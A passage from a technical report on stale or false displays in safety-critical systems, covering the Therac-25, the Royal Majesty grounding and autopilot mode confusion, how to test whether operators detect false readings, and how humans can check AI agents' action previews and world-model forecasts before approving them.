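3. The cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the software recorded that data entry was complete.
4. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom, all before the magnets were ready.
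5. The screen now showed electrons. A separate routine read the new entry and set the turntable for electrons.
6. The magnet routine was supposed to watch for edits, but a misplaced instruction made it stop watching after its first short delay, with several still to come. It missed the change.
7. When the magnets were ready, the software checked that data entry was complete. This record showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point. The software moved on and never looked up the beam settings again.

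The screen showed that the treatment was verified and the beam was ready. The "e" correctly showed the latest prescription and matched the turntable, but the beam settings still came from the prescription the operator had entered before her correction.

She turned the beam on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. Such pauses were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was trying to get off the table when the second dose hit him. He died five months after the accident, and later simulations suggested an overdose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. On April 11, a second patient in Tyler received an overdose after the same kind of edit and died within three weeks.

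The dose on the screen was probably false because the radiation had *saturated* the sensors, meaning it exceeded the most they could measure. According to a memo from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the program gave no warning of this. As with the level transmitter at Texas City, the display presented an out-of-range reading as an ordinary low one. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, ran into the same problem when he investigated. He first measured the overdose at about 804 rads, then realized that the sensor was saturated. After adjusting for that, he put the dose at over 4,000 rads.

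Hager and the operator worked out that the fault depended on typing speed, so a slow, careful test of the edit function would have passed every time. Hager had to practice before he could reproduce the fault reliably. An engineer at the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved a programming mistake. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the software's requirements, such as a condition that nobody planned for. The Royal Majesty accident is closer to this pattern, because the ship's receiver and autopilot both worked as their designers intended.

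### What should travel with a value

A value that can go out of date needs to be marked with its source, the time of the measurement it is based on, and a quality flag. The table shows what this information could have been in the two accidents.

| | Ship's position at 7:20 p.m. | Beam settings just before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Value | On the planned track | X-rays |
| Source | Dead reckoning | The prescription before the edit |
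| Time | Last satellite fix 30 hours ago | Looked up before the latest edit |
| Quality | Uncertain, perhaps by 15 miles | Out of date |

It's easy to record the wrong time when marking an estimate's age. The Royal Majesty's receiver kept calculating new positions, so a "last updated" label would have shown a recent time until the ship ran aground. The officers needed the time of the last satellite fix.

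Software can also use that time to estimate how far off the position might be. If a designer assumes that the ship could drift at up to 1 knot in any direction, the map can draw a circle around the estimated position with a radius of 1 mile for each hour since the last fix. At 7:20 p.m. the radius would have been 30 miles, and the circle would have included the southeast corner of Nantucket Shoals. The real display showed the ship on its track, with no indication that it could be anywhere else.

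For the Therac-25, a version number would work better than a clock time. The software could number each edit of the prescription and store that number with every hardware setting derived from it. After the operator's correction, the screen and the turntable would be at version 2 and the beam settings at version 1. The machine could keep the beam off until all the numbers matched.

Version numbers would catch an old command, but not a turntable that jammed on its way to a new position. They would also depend on the software they were meant to check. The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but its separate protective circuits blocked the beam, so the error only blew fuses and tripped breakers. AECL's corrections for the Therac-25 included a new circuit that shut off the beam after a single high pulse, independently of the software. But Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective,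 that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them.

The quality flag needs more than two settings. NMEA 0183 offered only valid or invalid, but a dead-reckoned position can be usable in the open sea after an hour and dangerous near a shoal after 30 hours. OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, marks each value as good, uncertain or bad, with more specific codes that can give the reason, such as a failed sensor or a substituted value. A dead-reckoned position would count as uncertain.

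OPC UA can also send two timestamps with a value, one for when the source produced it and one for when the server handled it. On the Royal Majesty both would have looked current, so the designer would still have needed to send the time of the last satellite fix separately.

### Where the flag disappears

A flag protects people only if every system that handles the value passes the flag on. On the Royal Majesty, the flag disappeared in two places.

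| Stage | What came in | What went out |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | No satellite signal | An estimated position, marked invalid |
| Autopilot | The position, marked invalid | The position, with no mark |
| Radar map | The position, with no mark | A ship symbol on the planned track |
| Officer plotting the chart | Coordinates beside "SOL" and "DR" | A fix on paper, with no mark |

The autopilot's programming discarded the flag, and the officers left out the letters when they copied the coordinates by hand. After that, nobody could tell from the map or the chart that the position was an estimate.

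A sensible rule is to give a calculated value the worst flag of any input it depends on. For example, the ship's distance from its planned track can't be flagged good if its position is flagged uncertain. A missing flag should count as unknown rather than good, because an older device may have no way to send one.

If designers apply the rule too strictly, it produces warnings that people learn to ignore. Suppose a display combines 20 independent inputs and each is good 99% of the time. All 20 will be good at once only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so the result will carry a warning for more than four hours a day. Designers have to decide which inputs matter enough to downgrade the result.

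Testing each device alone won't show whether the receiver's invalid flag reaches the radar map. After the grounding, engineers tested the Royal Majesty's receiver and found that it worked as designed, including the invalid flag. A better test is to disconnect the antenna on the complete system and watch the map. The receiver switches to dead reckoning within about three seconds, so if the map still shows an ordinary position after that, some system between the receiver and the map has dropped the flag.

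### Deciding when to interrupt

A flag on the screen may not be enough, since the officers missed one for 33 hours. But an alarm for every loss of satellites would have sounded during each spell of chopping, which usually lasted a few minutes, and the officers would have learned to ignore it. A 10-minute delay would have screened out most chopping, and at 0.51 knots the ship would have drifted only about 160 meters in that time. The alarm would have sounded at about 1:02 p.m. on the first day, before the cable briefly made contact again. In a narrow channel, 160 meters could be too far, so the delay would have to be shorter.

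The NTSB wanted such alarms to continue until somebody silenced them. Silencing the alarm doesn't make the position more certain, so the mark beside the position should stay until the receiver regains the satellite signal.

An alarm also has to give a reason that the operator can use. "Malfunction 54" meant that the dose was either too high or too low, but the hospital's manuals didn't explain even that. A radiation therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. A message that the dose sensor was beyond its range would have given the operator in Tyler a reason not to press the key again.

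## Testing whether operators can detect a false display

The officers of the Royal Majesty knew what the letters on the GPS receiver meant but missed them for 33 hours. At Three Mile Island, the crew could not have learned the relief valve's state from its indicator light, however long they watched it. These failures call for different tests. A formal check compares a model of the machine with what the display leads its user to believe, and shows whether the display provides the necessary information. To find out whether people notice that information, experimenters have to make the display false on purpose and watch what people do.

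### Comparing the machine with what the user believes

In the late 1990s Asaf Degani, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, began developing a formal check. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, build it from four descriptions:

- the machine's states, and the events that move it from one to another
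- the task, including what the user must be able to tell or predict
- the display
- the *user model*, meaning how a person who has learned the manual thinks the machine behaves

The analyst runs the machine and the user model side by side. Each time the machine changes state, the analyst works out what the user would see and moves the user model to match. The design fails if the machine does something that the user model does not account for, which is roughly what happened with "Malfunction 54" on the Therac-25. It also fails if events that look the same to the user can lead to two states that the task requires the user to tell apart.

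The lamp for the water tank's valve is wired to the command. The operator's task is to know at all times whether the valve is open. The user model comes from the lamp's label, so lit means open and dark means shut.

| Event | Actual state | Lamp | User's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Shut | Dark | Shut |
| Command to open | Open | Lit | Open |
| Command to shut, and the disk moves | Shut | Dark | Shut |
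| Command to shut, and the disk sticks | Open | Dark | Shut (false) |

The last two events look identical to the user, but one leaves the valve shut and the other leaves it open, so the display fails. If the analyst omits valve sticking from the machine model, the last row disappears and the same lamp with the same label passes.

If the model includes a valve that can stick, a lamp wired to a switch on the valve would pass, but it would fail once the analyst added the possibility that the switch jams off. A pass means only that the display is adequate for the faults the analyst included. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve had stuck open in testing a year before the accident, so anyone modeling it had good reason to include that fault.

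The model also has to match the equipment as built. Boeing's November 2014 instructions said the 737 MAX's disagree alert should not depend on the optional dial. An analyst who modeled those instructions would have missed that the software, as it stood after July 2015, did make the alert depend on the dial.

An analyst can search three or four states on paper, but needs a computer for real equipment. Twenty valves that can each be open, shut or stuck have about 3.5 billion combinations (3²⁰).

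Degani and colleagues also wanted to find the smallest display that would pass. In one example, a machine has four states and three buttons, and the user must never press a button that leads to state 4. A light that showed only "safe" or "unsafe" would be inadequate, because one button is harmless in state 1 but leads to state 4 from state 2. The user doesn't need to tell states 2 and 3 apart, though. Extra indications take up attention, so it's useful to know which ones the user doesn't need.

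### An altitude the pilots couldn't see

Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, apply this reasoning to the autopilot of a modern airliner. An aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet. At 7,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to "capture" mode and begins to level off gradually. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to go back down, and the pilot dials in the new altitude.

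If the new altitude is 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If it is 6,000 feet, the autopilot ignores it and the aircraft keeps climbing, with no altitude at which it will level off.

The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below 7,000 feet, where the capture began. That starting point changes from climb to climb, and the cockpit displays did not show it in advance or keep it afterwards. The pilot would have had to read the altimeter when the mode changed and remember the number. The same turn of the knob could therefore lead to a level-off or an unlimited climb, even when the display looked the same beforehand.

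The training manual didn't resolve this. According to Degani and colleagues, it implied that any setting behind the aircraft would cancel the level-off, which is false for 8,000 feet in this example. Correcting the manual wouldn't be enough, because a pilot who knew the rule would still not know the starting altitude. Degani and Heymann wanted the display to show either the starting altitude or, to save the pilot a calculation, whether the aircraft was going to level off.

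They support the analysis with a pilot's report to NASA. The aircraft was passing 26,500 feet on its way to 27,000 when controllers cleared it down to 24,000. The first officer dialed in 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet. The incident shows how easily a crew can miss a slow climb, but it isn't a clean example of the ambiguity, because the manual's rule, though wrong in general, gave the right prediction here.

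Degani and Heymann argue that what-if questions, simulations and experiments aren't systematic enough to cover every interaction between a pilot and an autopilot. That seems right for this interaction, because a test pilot would have had to dial in an altitude from a particular band during the short time that the autopilot was levelling off, and then do the same with an altitude outside the band. But Degani and Heymann's own model of the autopilot came from a long series of simulator flights. Any behavior that didn't appear in those flights would be missing from the model and from any proof based on it.

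A formal check also assumes that the user sees what is on the display. The Royal Majesty's receiver showed "DR" whenever the ship had no satellite position, so it would have passed a check in which the user's task was to know whether the ship had one.

### Failed sensors in displays that combine readings

Evidence on what people notice is limited. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions on Operator Performance* (2025) reviews the evidence for nuclear control rooms and finds few studies. Most of the report dates from a 2010 draft, and its advice has been in the agency's design guidelines since 2020.

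Much of the research concerns displays that combine many readings into one picture. In work for the NRC published in 1993, Neville Moray and his colleagues tested a graphic that joined values from 35 sensors into a curve representing the plant's steam cycle. They compared it with ordinary gauges, and with gauges plus a plot of pressure against temperature. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators watched nine recorded disturbances on a desktop computer. In one, a steam-generator pressure reading had failed and showed zero, and in another, a level reading drifted from normal to zero.

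All three groups detected and diagnosed faults better with the curve. But Moray and his colleagues didn't analyze the two sensor failures separately, so the study gives no detection rate for a false display. They did report in 1994 that one bad value bent the curve into a physically meaningless shape, although the plant was normal. On the gauges, the same failure left the other 34 readings usable.

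That distortion at least looks strange. A worse case is a false picture that looks reasonable, and Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson designed an experiment that could produce one. The NRC explains the problem with an example of theirs, a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out. The display shows the level and both flows, but only the level and the outflow have sensors. The computer calculates the inflow:

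*inflow = outflow + rate at which the tank is filling*

Suppose that 100 liters a minute are really going in and 100 coming out, so the level is steady. The level sensor then begins to drift upward, as if the tank were gaining 20 liters a minute. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Actual state | Display with two sensors | Display with three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Steady | Rising | Rising |
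| Outflow | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inflow | 100 | 120 (calculated) | 100 (measured) |

With two sensors, the operator sees a tank that is filling because more is going in than coming out. The readings agree because the false level produced the false inflow. With three sensors, the operator sees the level rising while the flows balance, so at least one reading must be wrong. The operator still can't tell from the third sensor which reading is false, because a faulty flow meter on a tank that was really filling could produce the same pattern.

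In the experiment, 44 college students ran a simulated pasteurizer, in four groups of 11. Two groups used a conventional piping diagram and two used an *ecological display*, which draws the relationships between readings as shapes and lines. In each pair, one group had a full set of sensors. The other had the minimum, and the computer derived the remaining values. On some trials the researchers made the process fail, and on others they made a sensor fail. The students had to work out what had gone wrong.

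| | Full sensors | Minimum sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological display | Best, and the only group not below 50% correct | Worst |
| Piping diagram | In between, below 50% | In between, below 50% |

The extra sensors helped most with the ecological display, which made the relationships visible. With the minimum set, the ecological display did slightly worse than the piping diagram, but Reising and Sanderson reported that this difference was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the ecological display lost its advantage than that it became harmful. The results are also weak support for the piping diagram, since students missed the correct diagnosis more than half the time in three of the four conditions.

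Operators can also notice a problem without identifying it correctly. In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, his dissertation on the same pasteurizer, Reising (1999) found that an ecological display built on values derived from distant sensors still helped people detect faults and reason about them, compared with a conventional display, but their final diagnoses were less accurate. He also found that sensor failures did not seem to harm steady-state control, so a smoothly running process is poor evidence that its operator has noticed a bad reading.

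Olivier St-Cyr and Kim Vicente studied sensors that were noisy rather than dead. In each of three experiments, 20 students controlled a simulation of two heated reservoirs, using either a plain diagram or one with added graphics showing relationships between variables. Noise on every sensor slowed both groups, and in the second experiment it slowed the graphics group more. The third experiment was more realistic because only selected sensors were noisy. This noise made no difference to the plain-diagram group but worsened the performance of the graphics group, who had to stop using the shapes they had relied on to control the simulation.

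None of this justifies going back to rows of gauges. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues reported a marked advantage for ecological displays in a study with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. The NRC also expects graphical displays to remain important and would rather limit the damage from failed sensors, partly by making derived values look different from measured ones. It admits this will get harder as more of the safety-critical information in control rooms becomes derived.

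### What professional crews did

The study closest to real operations is one of the smallest. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, two nuclear crews each worked through five accident scenarios in a simulator. The instruments worked properly in one scenario, while the other four had missing or incorrect indications, with medium degradation in two and high degradation in two.

The crews caught the bad indications in most of the scenarios, usually because one person pointed out an odd reading and the crew then checked it against other instruments. Sometimes they tested an indication by taking an action, such as opening a valve, and saw that the indication didn't move when it should have. When they missed a fault, they were busy with a part of the accident that didn't involve the failed instrument, or with the details of the procedure they were following.

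Crews lost time even when they detected the fault, and the failures sometimes led crews into the wrong procedure. The operators also said they trusted the displays less after incorrect readings than after missing ones. This supports blanking a value that is known to be bad, although blanking doesn't help when a sensor fails without giving any sign.

Training doesn't automatically help operators detect a false display. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) found in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* that practice on a simulated interface left people poorly prepared for the failure of one of its redundant instruments. The NRC recommends simulator training that includes degraded automation, which more practice with working instruments would not provide.

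### Showing how sure the automation is

A designer can show how confident the automation is in its output, instead of adding a sensor. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a motion simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so following a wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

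Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which couldn't help them decide whether it was right in a particular case. The others also saw continual updates of the aid's confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls due to ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

Experiments in driving simulators support the same conclusion but also found drawbacks. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, had 59 drivers supervise an automated car in snow. Drivers who were shown the uncertainty about the car's ability to drive took over faster when they needed to and trusted the car less, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. In *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues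 (2019), drivers with an uncertainty display took over more safely, but the display increased their workload and interfered with their other task.

Drivers can sensibly look away and save their attention for the moments that need it if the uncertainty reading is correct, but looking away is dangerous if the reading shows high confidence when the automation is wrong. A confidence display can show only the uncertainty that the automation detects. The Royal Majesty's receiver had detected the loss of its satellite signals, so a prominent confidence reading would probably have prevented the grounding. The computers on the Lion Air aircraft treated the misaligned vane's signal as valid because it passed an electrical check, so a confidence reading based on that check would have been high.

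Across these studies, people caught more false displays when the display gave them something to compare or a reason for doubt. The results conflict on whether combining readings helps, and Reising and Sanderson's experiment suggests that this depends largely on the sensor data supplied to the display. The drawbacks are less certain. Workload rose in one of the driving studies, but a score for correct diagnosis, like the one in the pasteurizer experiment, doesn't measure how much effort it takes to compare three readings, or how often an operator with more sensors would investigate a harmless disagreement between them during months of normal operation.

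### Why a simulator can flatter a display

The NRC acknowledges weaknesses in most of this research. The simulated plants were simple, with a few sensors instead of hundreds, and most participants were students still learning how to run them. Professionals might do better because they know what the readings should be, or worse because they have more screens to watch and years of experience with accurate instruments.

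A harder problem is that people taking part in a laboratory study of instrument failures are looking for them, while operators on an ordinary night shift aren't. In the Halden study, four of the five scenarios contained bad indications. The NRC cites one count of 385 reportable events involving digital instruments and controls at US nuclear plants over five years. With roughly 110 reactors running at the time, that is less than one a year per reactor, and not all of those events involved a false display.

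In one real event at a nuclear plant, the computer behind the overhead alarm panel locked up, and the crew worked for over an hour without its alarms before anyone realized. An operator noticed when a backup printer recorded an alarm but the matching window on the panel stayed dark.

### What to inject

A useful test starts from the formal check, which lists the cases where the display can fail to match the machine. The NRC describes a related method from Kim and Seong (2008), who used a plant simulator to record the pattern of indications that each serious accident and each sensor failure would produce. An operator could mistake one event for another if their patterns look alike, so the test should cover those pairs first.

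Experimenters can take more false displays to test from past failures. The last column of the table lists evidence that a participant could use to detect each one. The simulator has to reproduce this evidence, because without it participants would have no way to tell that the display is false, and the test would be uninformative.

| Fault to inject | Where something similar happened | Evidence to leave available |
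|---|---|---|
| The lamp follows the command while the valve sticks open | Three Mile Island | Temperature in the drain pipe |
| The position sensor fails at "closed" while the valve is open | Dresden Unit 2, a US nuclear plant | Rising temperature in the pool that receives the steam |
| The screens freeze at believable values | A chemical plant whose control computer was overloaded | No response on screen after a control action |
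| A calculated value reads slightly low | St. Lucie Unit 2, where operators exceeded the licensed power in 2006 | A separate measurement of power |
| An estimate appears without its mark | The Royal Majesty | A second position source |

Participants should control the simulation rather than only watch it, because a passive test would miss harmful actions like those at the chemical plant. While the operators there waited for the frozen screens to respond, they kept moving valves until some were fully open or fully shut, which made the upset worse and ended in an emergency shutdown.

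For a display with a confidence reading, the tester should also include trials in which the reading is high but the automation is wrong. Every test needs trials in which the process fails and the display is correct, and many in which nothing is wrong. Otherwise, a participant could get a perfect score by blaming the sensor every time.

### What to measure

1. Before the test, work out how long the operator has before the fault does damage. A detection after that deadline counts as a miss.
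2. Tell participants that they are there to run the process. Don't tell them that the study is about false displays.
3. Record when each participant first says or does something that shows doubt about the display, and measure the time from when the evidence became visible.
4. Record separately whether the participant identified the false reading, and whether the next action was safe.
5. Count false alarms in the trials without a display fault.
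6. Measure workload with a rating and with a second task, such as answering radio calls, because the time spent cross-checking has to come from somewhere.
7. Run the same trials with the old display, or without the new cue.

An operator's response to a prompt can be a poor measure of whether they detected a false display. One operator may accept a recommendation that looks wrong because that is the quickest way to get manual control, and another may reject a bad one for an irrelevant reason. Asking operators to explain their choices after each trial helps separate these cases, though the questions will make them more suspicious in the next trial.

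### How many trials a detection rate needs

Ten detections in ten trials sounds convincing, but a display that people catch only 75% of the time would produce that result about once in 18 attempts. If every trial is a success, the lowest true detection rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

*detection rate = 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)*

For ten trials, this gives 74%. The table turns the formula around and allows for a few misses.

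| Claim to support | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% detected | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

This number counts only trials with a fault, so trials without faults are additional. The tester also has to set the number in advance, because anyone who keeps adding trials until misses look rare enough will eventually get that result. The two Halden crews faced eight degraded scenarios between them. Detecting the fault in all eight would have supported a claim of only at least 69% detection, and they missed some. With only two crews, the researchers kept their analysis qualitative.

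The numbers are also valid only if the trials are independent, and repeated trials with one person aren't. Suppose ten people each do six trials, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure). By the usual correction, the 60 trials give about as much information as 60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.3), or 24, independent trials. With no misses, the minimum detection rate we can claim drops from 95% to about 88%.

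Each participant can be surprised only once. After the first false reading, participants watch for another, so only first exposures can support a claim about unexpected failures. To support a claim that at least 90% would detect the failure, a tester needs 29 people or crews who each face one surprise and all catch it. Later trials are still useful for comparing faults, but the tester should report them separately. The same limit applies to studies of whether people catch errors in an AI agent's plan.

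Few plants can find 29 crews. If a plant has six and all of them detect the fault, the result supports a detection rate of only 61%. But six crews can still expose a bad display. If a false indication would fool 30% of crews, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) that it fools at least one of the six. The designer can then ask any crew that was fooled what they saw.

Showing that a new display is better than an old one takes even more people. If the true detection rates are 50% and 80%, the tester needs about 39 people on each display, each facing one surprise, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Showing that false alarms are rare also takes many trials. Fifty-nine one-hour trials without a false alarm support a rate below 5% an hour, which could still mean eight false alarms a week in a control room staffed around the clock.

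## What an AI preview shows and which parts can be checked before acting

As with the tank controller's forecast, nobody can compare an AI agent's preview with the result until the agent has acted. But a preview also depends on facts about the present, and people can check many of those in advance.

### From a folder listing to a forecast

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to delete every file more than two years old from a shared folder. The agent might build its preview like this:

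1. *Observation.* At 9:00 the agent reads a list of the folder's 120 files and their dates.
2. *Estimated state.* It calculates that 45 files are more than two years old. It also assumes that nobody needs them, which the list doesn't show.
3. *Proposed action.* It writes a command to delete the 45 files.
4. *Predicted state.* A *world model*, the part of an AI system that predicts how a situation will change after an action, forecasts that 75 files will remain and that the other 45 will be in the recycle bin. This may be a separate program or the same language model that runs the agent.
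5. *Rendering.* The system turns the forecast into a picture or text.

The manager reads "45 old files will move to the recycle bin" beside a button marked "Approve". The sentence mixes a measurement from 9:00 with a forecast and leaves out the assumption. It can mislead the manager in four ways.

| Source of error | Example | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting state | At 9:20 a colleague adds five old contracts for a court case | Read the folder again |
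| Wrong dynamics | This server has no recycle bin, so deletion is permanent | Read the server's settings, or try the command on a copy |
| Action that executes differently | The command selects files by the date someone last opened them | List the files the command would select, without deleting them |
| Consequence left out of the rendering | Reports in other folders link to the deleted files | Search for links, if somebody thinks of it |

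Missing consequences are the hardest to check, because the reader has to think of something that the preview doesn't mention.

An action can also change between its description and its execution. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in which one model proposes an action in words, such as clicking the red button, and another converts it to screen coordinates. A preview based on the words will be wrong if the coordinates fall on a different button. Marking the spot on the current screenshot would let a user catch the error before the click.

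A preview's designer can use a sensor to measure the starting state, just as engineers could fit one to the relief valve at Three Mile Island. The predicted state can't be measured this way because it doesn't exist yet, so the comparison with a valve light doesn't extend to it.

A rehearsal on a copy comes closest to showing what an action will do. If an administrator runs the command on a copy of the folder, the result is a real measurement, though only of the copy. It would show that the server has no recycle bin, but not that a colleague is about to add another file. Some actions can't be rehearsed, such as emailing a customer to see how they reply.

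### A dry run that starts with a fresh reading

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, sets up servers, databases and firewalls from a text file called a configuration. It keeps a record, called the *state*, of the equipment it manages. Before changing anything, an engineer can run the *plan* command, which lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy.

Terraform produces this list by comparing the configuration with the record and working out which changes would remove the differences. It doesn't simulate the equipment. According to HashiCorp's *New Terraform Planning Options*, planning normally begins with a *refresh*, which updates the record from the live equipment. An engineer can skip the refresh to save time, but the plan then depends on a record that may be out of date.

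Suppose an engineer opened port 22 on a firewall during an emergency last night and forgot to close it. The configuration allows only port 443.

| | With a refresh | Without a refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Live firewall | 443 and 22 open | 443 and 22 open |
| Record used for the plan | 443 and 22 open | 443 open |
| Configuration | 443 open | 443 open |
| Plan | Close port 22 | No changes |

"No changes" correctly describes the record and the configuration, but an engineer could easily mistake it for a report on the firewall. HashiCorp cites changes made during an incident as a reason to use a separate refresh-only mode, which updates the record without altering the equipment.

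A fresh reading can also be wrong. HashiCorp's *Command*, an older manual page for the command that runs a refresh by itself, warns that it is unsafe if the user's credentials are misconfigured. A program logged in to the wrong account may find none of the expected servers and delete them all from its record. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* recommends the refresh-only option instead, because the old command accepts every update automatically.

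Even a refreshed plan covers only the equipment that Terraform manages, so a server that somebody created by hand won't appear. The cloud provider may also reject a planned change, for instance because the account has reached its quota. The plan does flag values that won't exist until after the change, such as a new server's address, by showing "known after apply" instead of a guess.

### Drawing the next screen

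Most office software has no dry run, so an agent that operates it needs another way to predict what an action will do. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, built a system that predicts the next screen in Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A language model reads the current screenshot and a proposed action, and writes a short description of what will change. An image model then edits the screenshot to match the description.

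The image model keeps the rest of the screen as it was, so if the description omits a change, that part of the picture looks the same as it would if the system had correctly predicted no change. The missing disagree alert on the 737 MAX was ambiguous in the same way.

The system learned from recordings of agents using Office. GPT-5 wrote the reference descriptions of what had changed and also graded the system's predictions against them. The average grade was 0.69 out of 1, up from 0.60 before training. A separate score for whether text in the pictures was readable and had the right meaning averaged 0.72.

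Guan and colleagues designed these pictures for AI agents rather than people. The agent proposes several actions, receives a predicted screen for each and chooses one. In one example, an agent had to add a password to an Excel workbook, and the predictions led it to click "Protect Workbook" rather than two irrelevant items. Task scores rose for all four agents tested, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. When agents received the written description as well as the picture, all four scored lower than with the picture alone, and two did worse than with no prediction. The researchers suggest that the text and picture sometimes conflicted, or that their errors added up.

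A realistic picture can also mislead a human reader, because a made-up number looks as definite as a correct one. A written forecast can describe a change in a total without giving the new figure, but a picture of the spreadsheet has to show something in the cell. And the picture leaves out anything that isn't on the screen, such as a formula on another sheet.

Longer forecasts are harder to get right. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three language models could pick which of two observations had followed an action. The models were right 77% to 86% of the time. Random choice would score 50%, so a model could reach 77% by identifying 54% of the answers and choosing at random on the rest. When the models had to write a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched a reference, or 85% to 95% with access to tutorials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the plans in the main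 test and also scored best, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Small errors accumulate over a long plan. If, for illustration, each step's forecast has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-step forecast is entirely right about 60% of the time and a twenty-step forecast about 36%. A designer can limit this buildup by previewing a few steps, letting the agent carry them out, then making a new preview from a fresh reading.

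### Naming what should appear

A forecast is more useful if it includes something specific to look for. *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents PreAct-Nav, an agent that navigates city streets and makes forecasts of this kind.

A navigation program proposes a short movement. If the current view doesn't show whether the movement would help, a video model generates a clip of what the camera should see along the way. A model that can interpret images then accepts or revises the movement and lists the visual cues to expect. After the agent moves, the same model compares those cues with the next real view and records whether the view supports the expectation, contradicts it or is inconclusive.

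In one example, the clip showed the agent facing a storefront instead of following the sidewalk. The agent revised the movement to the right, and a new clip showed the sidewalk continuing. After the agent moved, the real view supported that forecast.

PreAct-Nav keeps predictions separate from experience by including only real views in its record of past movements. If a predicted clip is incoherent or inconclusive, the agent relies on what it has already observed.

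Xie and colleagues tested the system on 4,634 recorded routes in places it hadn't seen. It raised the success rate from 77.8% to 83.4%, but most of the gain came from other parts of the system. A version with the same memory and review of actions, but no video forecasts, reached 82.4%. Adding the forecasts fixed about 55 failed routes but caused about 8 others to fail. The forecasts added 3.7 percentage points on routes over 20 meters and 0.3 on shorter ones.

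These routes came from recordings, so each movement took the agent to the nearest recorded camera position, and pedestrians and cars couldn't react to it. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a real robot, but one demonstration can't establish a success rate. They acknowledge that the clips can be ambiguous or inconsistent, and that generating them takes most of the computation.

### When a correct forecast doesn't help

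Better forecasts might be expected to produce larger gains. Two studies tested this by giving agents forecasts with almost no errors.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine models on two grid games, navigation, and robot manipulation. Before acting, an agent could try any action in an exact copy of the environment. Access to the copy lowered the average success rate for six models, left it unchanged for one, and raised it by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The largest fall was eight points, for Llama 4 Maverick, which used the copy in almost every task. Requiring agents to use the copy before acting made the results even worse.

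Some agents kept simulating without making progress, and others misread the results. Agents that simulated more often succeeded less often, although harder tasks may have caused both. In related tests on questions about images, Qian and colleagues found that agents often used a simulation to confirm their first guess, so a plausible simulation could reinforce a wrong one. The researchers recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

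Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 360 everyday desktop tasks. At each step, one model proposed three actions and a second model, the judge, chose one. In the version with forecasts, the researchers ran each proposed action in a virtual machine, saved the real screenshots that resulted, and restored the machine to its earlier state. Each task also came with a tutorial.

The table gives results for one of their models, with up to 50 actions per task.

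| What the judge saw | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Tutorial, no forecast | 57.4% |
| Tutorial and true screenshots one step ahead | 57.5% |
| Tutorial and true screenshots two steps ahead | 57.7% |
| Tutorial and true screenshots three steps ahead | 58.0% |

None of these gains was statistically significant. Without tutorials, giving the agent true screenshots from two steps ahead raised its success rate from 47.4% to 50.6%, but screenshots from one step ahead didn't help. Forecasts may therefore be most useful when the agent has no tutorial to follow.

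Nguyen and colleagues then used another AI model to classify 2,116 failures from the runs with true screenshots. Most often, the agent failed to recognize whether the task was finished. It might end a task too early even when shown an accurate picture of the result. The study covered only three models from the Qwen family, and larger models or judges trained to use forecasts might do better.

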